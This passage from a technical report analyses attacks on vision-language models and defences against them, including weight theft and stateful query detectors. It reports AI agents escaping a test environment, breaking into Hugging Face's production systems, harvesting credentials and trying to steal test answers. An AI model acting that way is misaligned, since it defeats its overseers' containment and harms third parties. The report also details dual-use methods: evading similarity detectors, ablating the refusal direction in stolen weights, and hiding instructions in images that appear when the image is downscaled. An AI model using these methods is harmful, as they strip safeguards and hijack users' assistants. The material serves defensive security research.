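Later researchers needed to know less about the target. According to Khaled and colleagues, Correia-Silva's team copied image classifiers using public pictures, some unrelated to the target's task. Orekondy's team did so without knowing the target's training data or internal design.

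Khaled and colleagues found that training a classifier on optimized images, known as adversarial training, can make it easier to copy. Copies of adversarially trained classifiers were up to 1.2 times as accurate as copies of ordinary ones and needed less than three-quarters of the queries. The copies also gained some of the original's robustness. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, robust encoders made better surrogates than ordinary ones, so a robust copy might be especially useful to an attacker. This could reduce the combined benefit of robustness and secrecy, though it isn't a reason to leave a model undefended.

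A VLM is much harder to copy than a digit classifier, which chooses among ten labels. Angell and colleagues' imitation experiment is a closer comparison. It made text jailbreaks transfer better between language models, but it didn't involve images.

### Detecting runs of similar images

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed detecting query-based attacks by the runs of similar images they produce. Their detector stores the images each user has sent. It converts each new image into a vector and measures the average distance to the user's nearest earlier images. If the distance is too small, the detector flags the user.

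The Zer0-Jack team briefly tested a version of this detector. They computed CLIP vectors for the images from successive iterations and found an average distance of 739 between each vector and its ten nearest neighbors. They concluded that a detector with a threshold below 50 would hardly affect the attack. But they don't report how far apart ordinary users' images are, so it is unclear whether a much higher threshold would cause false alarms. They also appear to have compared only the updated images. A service would see both test images in every pair, and those two differ far less from each other.

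Attackers can adapt to these detectors, however. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) first probed how similar two queries could be without triggering a detector, then made later queries different enough to avoid detection. Against recent detectors for image classifiers, this raised the attacks' success rates from almost 0% to almost 100%. Evaluations that ignored adaptive attacks had therefore overstated the detectors' protection, much as Nasr and colleagues found with defences for language models.

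Evasion can still have consequences for the attacker, especially if the service closes accounts instead of just rejecting queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the total number of queries is a poor measure of an attack's burden on the attacker, because a query that the system recognizes as bad can lead to throttling or suspension and is therefore worse for the attacker than an ordinary one. Their redesigned attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer bad queries, but often needed many more queries overall.

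By this measure, jailbreaks are riskier to develop than perception attacks. If Zer0-Jack needs 5,390 queries, the attacker sends the same harmful request thousands of times, and any of those queries could trigger a check on the text. A seller who wants the model to mistake a handgun for a vase can ask it to describe each version of a photograph, and only the handgun or the similarity between the images might attract attention.

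### What the queries would cost

GPT-6 Astra doesn't return token probabilities, so an attacker would need a method that works from text, such as HardPatch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose each query uses 1,000 input tokens for the image and question, and 200 output tokens for reasoning and the answer. The cost per query is then

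$$1{,}000 \times \frac{\$10}{1{,}000{,}000} + 200 \times \frac{\$50}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.02$$

The 300 queries at the top of the reported range would cost $6, and the maximum of 80,049 would cost about $1,600. More tokens per query would raise both costs, and spending either amount would not guarantee success. Chen and colleagues spent about $0.80 per request on their GPT-4o attack. A cost of $1,600 would deter someone selling one cracked phone, but not an organized group expecting a large payoff. Price alone is therefore weak protection, and a service that detects tens of thousands of similar images has a better chance of stopping the attack.

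### How far the monitored channel protects a model

When a model's weights are closed, an attacker who wants to optimize an image directly against it has to send queries that the developer can monitor. This is a benefit of secrecy even if the queries eventually reveal a useful gradient, but it would be lost if the weights were stolen.

The benefit also depends on what the developer looks for. OpenAI describes classifiers that check GPT-5.6's outputs for cyber and biological misuse as the model writes them. A classifier that checks only outputs has little to flag while a jailbreaker's attempts are still failing. OpenAI also advises businesses that build on its models to send a stable identifier for each user, which could help link queries that arrive through one company's account. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors for misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by the model itself. The guidance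 doesn't mention a detector for repeated similar images, though OpenAI could run one without announcing it.

Attackers can lower their risk of detection by building images on public surrogate models and querying the target only to check them. For perception attacks, two or three checks may be enough, and a few different pictures sent with an ordinary question look like normal use. Training a substitute model takes many more queries, but they can be varied and harmless, so a detector for near-duplicate queries would probably miss them.

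Spreading queries across accounts would weaken any detector that examines each user separately. A developer could compare images across all users, but it would have to store information about everyone's pictures and would probably get more false alarms, since many people upload the same memes, logos and product photos. Some business customers also pay for services that promise not to retain their data, which may limit how much a detector can store.

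Restricting attackers to a monitored channel therefore adds the most protection against image jailbreaks. Jailbreak images built on other models transfer less well, the strongest query attack needs token probabilities that many leading models no longer return, and each failed attempt can expose the attacker's purpose. Attackers who want the model to misperceive an image can learn from ordinary descriptions and often need only a few, so monitoring gives a developer much less chance to stop them.

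## Case reports: weight leaks and image attacks that have occurred

Once attackers have a copy of a model, its developer can't watch for suspicious queries they run on that copy. In February 2023 Meta began offering LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread too widely for Meta to recall them. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early-access customer.

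*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites both cases as irreversible leaks of leading models, though it treats one as arguable. In each case, the leak apparently came from someone with legitimate access to the weights, not from a break-in. Both models handled only text, so neither leak gave attackers a vision encoder.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed thefts of model weights from closed developers as of December 2025, although it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including one that affected Microsoft's email systems.

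A company can also expose its weights by mistake. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who registered a Hugging Face account under a company's name. Employees took it for the official account, joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could read and alter.

### The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face stores customers' private models as well as public ones, so the intrusion could have exposed many companies' weights at once.

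The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and were apparently trying to steal the solutions. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions over four and a half days, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

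The agents probably took no customer's private weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported no tampering with public models, but the company was still checking whether the agents had accessed customer data. The company's later timeline reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or a related test.

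This is good evidence, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that nothing was taken. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents collected database, code-repository and cloud credentials from servers in four regions. Agents looking for weights instead of test answers might have used that access very differently.

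The agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI itself and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report any loss of weights. But the company's security alert came on July 19, six days after the last recovered action against Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face had announced the breach. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and a steady two megabytes per second is enough to copy one terabyte in six days.

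### Routes to theft and RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 current senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It sorted them into nine groups:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system, for example through a less secure copy
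- attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation on a model's answers
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or extorting people

Most of these methods have already worked against other kinds of computer systems. Some are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Experts judged eight of the 38 routes to be feasible for states but probably not for criminals or insiders. They agreed less about the abilities of states than about those of weaker attackers, and were very unsure about the attacks specific to AI.

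OpenAI's agents used several routes on the list, including unknown software flaws and credentials that users had accidentally made public. The list doesn't include theft by a developer's own model. That omission looks more serious now, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by which attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

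| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |

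SL5 should stop even top-priority operations by the most capable states. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters a great deal for a secret that many employees handle, because SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

RAND expects the size of frontier models to make theft easier to notice or prevent, but a vision encoder is much smaller than the full model. Stored at two bytes per parameter, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned earlier takes up 144 gigabytes, and its encoder less than 1.5. If hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second (an invented figure), copying the whole model would take 40 hours, and copying the encoder at most 25 minutes. In the experiments by Mei and colleagues, access to the encoder alone was enough to ruin a model's captions. A developer worried about perception attacks therefore needs to guard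 the encoder separately, even though it would be of little use to a thief who wanted to run the model.

### What developers promise

Public commitments are mostly well below SL5. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitments. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

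After the July intrusion, OpenAI said it was "further controlling access to model weights", isolating risky workloads from the internet and testing its defences continuously. It didn't say which kinds of attackers the new controls should stop, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it has kept its promise.

Anthropic has withdrawn a promise to delete, as a last resort, the weights of a model it couldn't secure well enough. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in developers' safety policies, quotes the promise from an earlier version of Anthropic's policy: "In the security context, we will delete model weights." The later documents instead describe regular testing and independent review of security controls. Anthropic announced that it was replacing hard unilateral commitments with more achievable ones, but didn't mention the promise to delete weights.

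Defences against the most capable states are not yet in place. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers, published the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in 2026. The group wants these companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put nation-state-level security in place within six months of deciding to. For now, a developer planning for image attacks should assume that a determined state could obtain its weights.

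### What changes when weights leak

Once attackers have the weights, they can switch from transfer to white-box attacks, test each image on their own machines, and send only the finished one. A monitor that looks for long series of similar queries would not detect this. A jailbreak that previously depended on an uncertain transfer attack could then take only a few hundred optimization steps.

Some parts of the deployed product would remain secret, including the developer's hidden instructions to the model, its filters and perhaps the way it resizes images. An attacker can allow for this by optimizing one image over many plausible versions:

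$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{loss}\big(r_k(x+\delta),\, s_k\big)$$

Here $r_k$ is one way the service might resize the image $x$ with the change $\delta$ applied, and $s_k$ is one guess at the hidden instructions and the user's question. The more of these combinations the image works on, the more likely it is to work on the real service. Filters that run outside the model are harder to account for because the stolen weights don't include them.

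Leaked weights would help perception attacks on some models more than on others. Transfer attacks already fool some closed models in nearly every test, so exact gradients from a leak could hardly raise the success rate on those models. Exact gradients might help much more with causing small, precise errors, such as making a cracked phone screen look intact.

A company can't replace leaked weights as easily as a cryptographic key. It has to withdraw or retrain the model, and until it does, every product running that model is exposed, including copies that business customers run on their own premises and that the developer may not be able to update. The company also can't respond until it discovers the theft, which may be hard to notice because copying weights leaves the originals in place.

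Someone who steals a model's weights has less need for image jailbreaks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that anyone who obtains the weights could remove the model's safeguards and redistribute it. Removing them can take little effort. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning undid much of a small model's safety training, though the researchers weren't trying to remove it.

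A more direct method doesn't need any training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed in 2024, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on one direction in their internal vectors. They found it by subtracting the average vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. If $\hat r$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced each weight matrix $W$ that writes to those vectors with

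$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W$$

Since $\hat r^{\top}W' = 0$, the edited matrices' outputs have no component along the refusal direction. After the edit, the models answered most harmful requests and kept most of their other abilities. A thief who can edit the weights this way has no reason to attach an optimized image to every request.

Running a stolen model isn't a serious obstacle for such a thief either. RAND estimated in 2024 that generating text with a leading model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Computing gradients takes more memory than generating answers, so anyone with the hardware to build a white-box image jailbreak for the stolen model could also run an edited copy of it.

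After a leak, optimized images matter mainly for attacks on other people's deployments, such as a marketplace's image filter or a shopper's assistant, because these still run the original model and the thief can't edit that copy. Jailbreak images could still help people without powerful computers. One person could use the stolen weights to build a universal image and share it with thousands, who would attach it to requests on the official service. But the developer could block an image that circulated so widely, and the service's text filters would still apply.

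### How real attackers have worked

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, the 2022 position paper by Apruzzese and colleagues discussed earlier, includes a case study of a commercial system that recognizes phishing pages partly by their appearance. The pages that got past it used basic image editing, such as blurring, cropping or leaving out the imitated company's logo. This is close to an image attack on a VLM, because the attackers needed software to misread a picture that people would still trust.

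Later reports on the misuse of language models describe similarly simple methods. Google's threat analysts reported in January 2025 that hackers had tried to get around Gemini's safeguards with basic measures or publicly available jailbreak prompts, and had failed. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators got Claude to help by claiming to work for a security firm doing defensive tests and by splitting the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own, rather than by using an optimized input.

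The Hugging Face intrusion fits this pattern too, although its attackers were AI agents. They used a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and flaws in ordinary software. No published account describes an input optimized to fool a neural network.

These cases come mostly from hacking and phishing, so they provide little evidence about some of the people with the strongest reasons to alter an image. For example, a report on state-sponsored hackers would not cover a seller trying to get a banned item past a marketplace's filter. The cases also don't show that gradient attacks are too difficult for criminals, who may not bother with them while easier methods still work.

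### Text in pictures

Writing words on a picture is one of the easier attacks and requires no knowledge of the model's weights. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple and showed it to CLIP, which classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, many of which contain writing, so it gives an object's written name much the same vector as a picture of the object.

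Current VLMs are better at telling an object from its label, but they still read the label, and many will follow instructions written in an image. The FigStep jailbreak exploits this by drawing a harmful request as a title above an empty numbered list, then asking the model in harmless words to fill in the items. Because the harmful words are in the image, safety training on text may not work against them. In the *PHANTOM* tests, readable text placed among distracting pictures also beat the optimized image on every closed model.

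An attacker can also use text against other people's assistants and make it nearly invisible to those people. In October 2025, the browser company Brave described a test on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Brave's researchers wrote instructions on a web page in faint blue letters on a yellow background. When a user took a screenshot of the page and asked Comet about it, the assistant read the hidden text as a command. The dishonest seller could try the same trick by writing "the screen is in perfect condition" in one shade of grey over another.

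Hidden weights don't block any of these attacks, because the attacks exploit the model's ability to read, which developers build in deliberately. Optimized images still have one advantage because they contain no words for a text filter to find. A service that extracts and checks all the text in a picture could catch the seller's grey sentence but would miss a change that moves the encoder's vectors directly.

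### Instructions that appear when an image shrinks

Many VLM services shrink large photographs so that they have fewer pixels to process. An attacker can exploit this step with an image that looks ordinary at full size but shows different content when shrunk.

Suppose a service shrinks a picture from 2,240 pixels on each side to 224 using the simplest method, which keeps one pixel from every 10-by-10 block. The attacker draws a message as a 224-by-224 image, then copies its pixels into the positions that the service will keep. The model receives only the message, although just 1% of the original picture's pixels have changed, as scattered dots.

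More common methods compute each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones. Two standard versions use 4 or 16 pixels per block, which leaves most of the picture without influence unless the software first blurs it. Shrinking is still simple arithmetic. For one colour channel $X$, the result is $AXB$, where the matrices $A$ and $B$ depend only on the method and the two sizes. Xiao, Chen and colleagues showed in 2019, in *Seeing is Not Believing*, that an attacker can look for the smallest change $\Delta$ that produces a chosen small picture $T$:

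$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert \Delta \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert A(X+\Delta)B - T\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The altered pixels must also stay between 0 and 255. Standard optimization software can solve this problem, and the attacker doesn't need the weights because the formula contains no neural network. The perturbation budget that researchers use for optimized images is a poor guide here, because the few pixels that matter may change by 200 or more while the picture as a whole looks almost the same.

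The security company Trail of Bits tried the method on commercial products in August 2025. Its researchers uploaded a harmless-looking image to Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant. The shrunken version of the image contained instructions, and the assistant followed them by sending data from the user's calendar to an outside email address. This worked because a connected tool could act without the user's approval. The researchers also got hidden instructions through to Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and other products.

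An attacker still has to find out which method the service uses to shrink images and what size it produces. Trail of Bits did so with test pictures such as checkerboards and concentric circles, which come out differently under each method. This takes only a few harmless-looking queries, so the monitoring that makes query-based jailbreaks risky would offer little protection. Like the Comet test, this was a demonstration by researchers. It shows that the method worked on real products in 2025, but not how often criminals have used it.

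### How much missing cases prove

The absence of confirmed weight thefts is limited evidence that none have occurred, because victims don't always report breaches. CryptoSlate, citing the New York Times, reports that someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in 2023 and stole details of its technology. OpenAI's executives told staff that April but didn't inform the public or the police, reasoning that the intruder was a private individual and hadn't taken customer or partner data. The public learned of it more than a year later. Hugging Face, by contrast, disclosed its 2026 intrusion within days, before it had finished investigating.

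The most capable thieves are the least likely to appear in public records. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public. RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years. The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore fairly good evidence that no criminal has posted a leading closed model online, since people would notice, but very weak evidence that no intelligence service has a private copy.

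Image attacks may be even harder to count. If a filter mistakes a handgun for a vase, the platform sees an ordinary error, if it notices at all. Nobody is likely to inspect the pixels, and the buyer has no reason to complain. Suppose that 20 such attacks had taken place and that each had a 5% chance of ending up in a public report. These numbers are invented, but the chance that none would surface is

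$$(1-0.05)^{20} \approx 36\%$$

So having no reports would be unsurprising even if a handful of people were already using the method. It would be much stronger evidence that there had not been thousands of attacks, because at the same reporting rate some of them would almost certainly have become public.

Platforms could improve on this guesswork by auditing pictures they already store. A marketplace could take a random sample of past listings, have several models describe each photograph before and after slight blurring, and ask people to check those where the descriptions disagree. The audit would miss an image that fools every model even after blurring, unless people also checked a random share of the rest.

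## Defences: what they achieve, what they cost and how much to invest

Many defences alter the picture before the model reads it, for example by blurring every upload. Others retrain the vision encoder, look for signs of tampering, or limit what can happen after the model misreads a picture. A developer can use all of these whether or not its weights stay private. Their costs differ enormously, and most of them perform much better in tests where the attacker doesn't know about them.

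### Cleaning the picture

Zhao and colleagues cleaned their M-Attack-V2 images in two ways before sending them to three older commercial models. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice. Diffusion cleaning, known as DiffPure, adds random noise to the picture and then uses an image generator to remove it. After $t$ noise steps, the picture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\eta$$

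where $x$ is the upload, $\eta$ is random noise and $a_t$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. The noise drowns out the attacker's changes, and the generator then fills in detail of the kind it has learned from ordinary pictures. The researchers used 25 steps for mild cleaning and 75 for strong cleaning. On a common schedule of 1,000 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of about 12 at step 25 and 31 at step 75, on the scale of 0 to 255. The attack's perturbation budget was 16.

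The table gives the attack's success rates in percent.

| Cleaning | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 67 | 97 |
| JPEG compression | 97 | 68 | 82 |
| Mild diffusion cleaning | 72 | 20 | 56 |
| Strong diffusion cleaning | 7 | 6 | 8 |

JPEG compression made almost no difference on two of the three models. Strong cleaning reduced the attack's success rate to within a few points of what the judge's mistakes alone might produce. But Zhao and colleagues note that cleaning at this strength approaches regenerating the image, which is a serious drawback when small details matter. Even if nobody has tampered with the image, the generator might replace fine detail with something plausible, removing the crack from the seller's phone screen or turning an 8 on a receipt into a 3. The study doesn't measure how cleaning affects answers about unaltered pictures. Strong cleaning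 may also require 75 runs of the generator for every upload.

The attacks in this test were not adaptive, because the researchers reused their existing images and did not optimize any through the cleaner. Even so, after mild cleaning M-Attack-V2 succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-4o and 56% on Gemini, compared with 43% and 32% for its predecessor, M-Attack. An attacker who expected cleaning could do better by running the cleaner inside the optimization and averaging over the random noise, as Athalye and colleagues did to attack randomized defences of image classifiers. The success rates of 6% to 8% therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the cleaner, and could be higher for one who does.

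Simpler filters remove less of the attack. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy introduced VISTA, an attack that covers parts of a picture, queries a model about the result, and uses the answers to choose where to concentrate the changes. They tested eight filters on 50 VISTA images, again without adapting the attack to the filters. After JPEG compression or resizing, the attack still succeeded 90% to 96% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-5. Averaging neighbouring pixels worked best, but still left success rates of 62% and 56%.

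The researchers also uploaded 100 VISTA images by hand through the web pages of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 92% succeeded. The average success rate through the APIs was 79%, so the images they selected may have been stronger than usual. The test still suggests that any processing these services applied to uploads did little to stop the attack.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) had better results with strong random transformations in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. The transformations raised an ordinary model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, with little loss on clean pictures. In this test, the attacker had the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations. The defence therefore relied on keeping its design secret, which Kerckhoffs advised against. Its drawbacks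 are small enough to make it worth using, but a developer should expect it to weaken once attackers find out about it.

### Training the encoder to resist

Adversarial training changes the encoder itself. One common version solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\lVert F_\theta(x+\delta) - F_0(x) \big\rVert^2$$

where $F_0$ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and $F_\theta$ is the copy in training. For each picture $x$, the inner search looks for the change $\delta$ that pushes the copy's vector furthest from the original one. The training step then adjusts the weights to pull it back. FARE, the robust version of CLIP that Mei and colleagues used as a surrogate, comes from this kind of training.

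*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) describes DAFT, a method that adds a second loss to pull the altered picture's vector towards the picture's own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption. The researchers put several robust encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and attacked the whole model using all its weights, with a perturbation budget of 4. The table gives average caption scores and the percentage of questions answered correctly. The last two columns show results for one of the four question sets, which tests reading text in pictures.

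| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked | Reading text, clean | Reading text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 102.4 | 3.1 | 55.3 | 0.4 | 45.3 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 20.9 | 43.0 | 21.3 | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| FARE | 82.7 | 30.6 | 48.1 | 23.6 | 26.4 | 9.4 |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 32.7 | 47.5 | 24.5 | 25.2 | 8.7 |

The attacks computed gradients through the robust encoders, so these gains don't depend on secrecy, which makes them better evidence than the cleaning results. But the gains are modest. With DAFT, the model still got three-quarters of the questions wrong under attacks that used a quarter of the budget researchers usually allow against commercial models. The attacks were also untargeted, so the results don't show how well the encoder resists an attacker who wants one particular false description.

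DAFT lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points on clean questions and by 20 points on reading text, which is a large loss for a product that handles receipts or screenshots. However, the robust encoders did slightly better than ordinary CLIP on one question set, which uses photographs taken by blind people.

A rough calculation shows when the trade would pay. At a budget of 4, DAFT gained 24.1 points on attacked pictures. If attackers have altered a share $q$ of all pictures, the robust encoder gives more correct answers overall only when

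$$24.1\,q > 7.8\,(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > 24\%$$

For reading text, the threshold is about 70%, and no ordinary service faces attacks on that scale. If attackers had altered one picture in 1,000, the switch would be justified only if each error they caused did more than 300 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That might be true for a filter that keeps weapons off a marketplace, but it is unlikely for an app that captions holiday photographs.

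DAFT's training used ten attack steps for every update to the encoder, so each update took roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. Two data-centre graphics cards were enough because the team only fine-tuned an existing encoder on a small dataset. In the survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu (2026) warns that such training takes substantial computing resources and may not protect against every kind of attack. It may not help with naturally occurring variations in images either. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), which tested models on such variations, robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

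Newer methods lose less accuracy. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a method that avoids much of the accuracy loss from standard adversarial fine-tuning and also works on LLaVA. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) trained its encoder on attacked pictures from the start instead of adapting an existing one. A LLaVA model with this encoder scored 45.1 on reading text, compared with 27.1 for FARE and 20.4 for TeCoA. Ordinary CLIP scored about the same as the new encoder in the DAFT study, although the new encoder is larger and accepts larger pictures.

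The same study tested an attack that makes the model call an email tool. The attack succeeded every time with an ordinary encoder and never with the robust ones. The study's targeted attacks completely broke ordinary models at budgets of 4 and 16, but its own model remained robust at both.

Malik and colleagues also found that large-scale training on attacked pictures and their captions matters most. Their encoders raised caption scores under strong attack by an average of 28 points over earlier robust encoders, and accuracy on questions by 11.7 percentage points. To screen candidate encoders before paying to train a full VLM, they fit a linear map from each candidate's vectors to CLIP's and check how well the result classifies attacked pictures. Encoders trained only on ImageNet did poorly on this test.

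Malik and colleagues found that adversarial training of a whole VLM made it worse on both clean and attacked images when the encoder was an ordinary one, but more robust when the encoder was already robust. A developer therefore can't count on fixing a fragile encoder by training the rest of the model around it. Their robust models also produced much less toxic text under white-box image jailbreaks, even though they had not trained them against jailbreaks. One investment in the encoder can therefore reduce both perception attacks and image jailbreaks.

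### Detecting altered pictures

A detector flags suspicious uploads without changing the model. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares a picture with 70 general phrases about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. An attack may produce a confident wrong answer but still leave an unusual pattern in how the picture matches the other phrases. The detector also measures how much the pattern changes when the picture is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast. A small neural network combines 43 such measurements into one score.

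The researchers measured how often the detector gives a random altered picture a higher score than a random clean one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The result was 91% to 99.9% for attacks of the kind the detector had trained on. When the attacker also optimized against the detector, the average fell to 79% on one collection of pictures and 84% on another. Four simpler detectors reached 65% to 75% under the same conditions. All these tests used small pictures and CLIP-style classifiers, not full VLMs.

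Even if attackers didn't adapt to the detector, its false alarms would cause trouble at scale. In one test, it caught 93% of altered pictures and flagged 5% of clean ones. At those rates, a platform that received a million uploads, 100 of them attacks, would catch about 93 attacks and flag about 50,000 innocent pictures. The platform could not reasonably block everything flagged. It could send flagged pictures for a slower check, but it would have to pay for about 50,000 of those checks. The detector itself runs the encoder on four versions of each picture, which takes about 29 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 6 for a simple check of the model's confidence.

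*VALD* (2026) proposes two stages to limit this overhead. A fast first stage passes most clean pictures. For the rest, the system compares the model's answers to several slightly altered versions of the picture and keeps what they agree on. The paper acknowledges that this fails when the model makes the same error on every version, and that passing more pictures at the first stage raises the risk of missing an attack.

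M-Attack and M-Attack-V2, among the strongest perception attacks, optimize over random crops, so a model may often make the same error on every slightly shifted copy of their images. Tests of a detector that relies on disagreement between copies should therefore include these attacks, and preferably a version optimized against the detector.

### Filtering answers and limiting actions

An output filter examines the model's answer instead of the image. It suits image jailbreaks because the attacker benefits only if the harmful content reaches them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes several ways to detect misuse, including classifiers that estimate the probability of harm, monitors that use the model's internal activations, and manual audits. It also recommends restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Developers can use all of these measures without knowing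 how an image caused the model to comply.

Filters can also fail. An attacker can ask for the answer in encoded form or in harmless-looking pieces, and Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat most of the language-model defences they tested. A stricter filter refuses more legitimate requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. The rates of missed attacks and false refusals depend on the product, so a developer has to measure both on its own traffic.

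Output filters do little against perception attacks. If a model describes a handgun as a vase of flowers, the answer contains nothing to flag. A second model could check the photograph, but its errors may not be independent of the first model's. Two models that are each fooled 60% of the time would both be fooled 36% of the time if their errors were independent, and up to 60% if the same images fooled both. Attackers who rely on transfer try to increase that overlap by optimizing an image on several encoders at once.

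For an agent, the more dependable protection is to limit what it can do after a mistake. The expected loss from an attacked picture is roughly

$$P(\text{model fooled}) \times P(\text{harmful action goes through} \mid \text{model fooled}) \times \text{loss}$$

Better encoders reduce the first factor, permission limits reduce the second, and spending caps reduce the third. These two limits work equally well against optimized images, written instructions and ordinary mistakes, and they keep working after a leak. Google DeepMind's paper supports a similar approach to models with harmful aims of their own, which is to treat the model as an untrusted insider and control what it can access.

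An agent that asks for approval at every step saves its user little time, so an operator can reserve approval for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. The approval screen should show the original photograph, because a shopper who sees only the agent's summary, "used phone, screen intact", will probably repeat the agent's mistake and approve the purchase.

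Developers have published some measurements of related attacks in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. OpenAI reported in its January 2025 card for Operator, an agent that used websites through screenshots, that the final model followed planted instructions in 23% of 31 test scenarios, down from 62% without mitigations. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 that safeguards raised the prevention rate for such attacks from 71% to 89%. Both tests used instructions that the model could read, so neither result shows how often an optimized image would succeed. Such an image may still cause a model that has learned to resist written commands to mistake a cracked screen for an intact one.

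A more useful disclosure would give success rates for images optimized with and without access to the weights, using the same starting pictures, perturbation budget and judge. Customers could then see how much of the protection comes from keeping the weights secret, without attackers learning how to build such an image.

### How much a leak would add

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when hidden weights matter most. Let $t$ be the success rate of the best transfer attack and $p$ the probability that the weights leak. If an attack always succeeds after a leak, the expected success rate is

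$$S = (1-p)\,t + p = t + p\,(1-t)$$

With a leak probability of 5%, the results are:

| Transfer success before a leak | Expected success, including the possible leak | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| 5% | 9.75% | 4.75 points |

The 60% case resembles perception attacks on GPT-6 Astra. The possibility of a leak hardly changes the risk, because the attacker usually succeeds without one. Halving the probability of a leak would reduce the attacker's expected success rate only to 61%, while halving the transfer rate would reduce it to 33.5%. A developer worried about perception attacks should spend its next dollar on the encoder or on limiting the consequences of an attack, unless better weight security is far cheaper.

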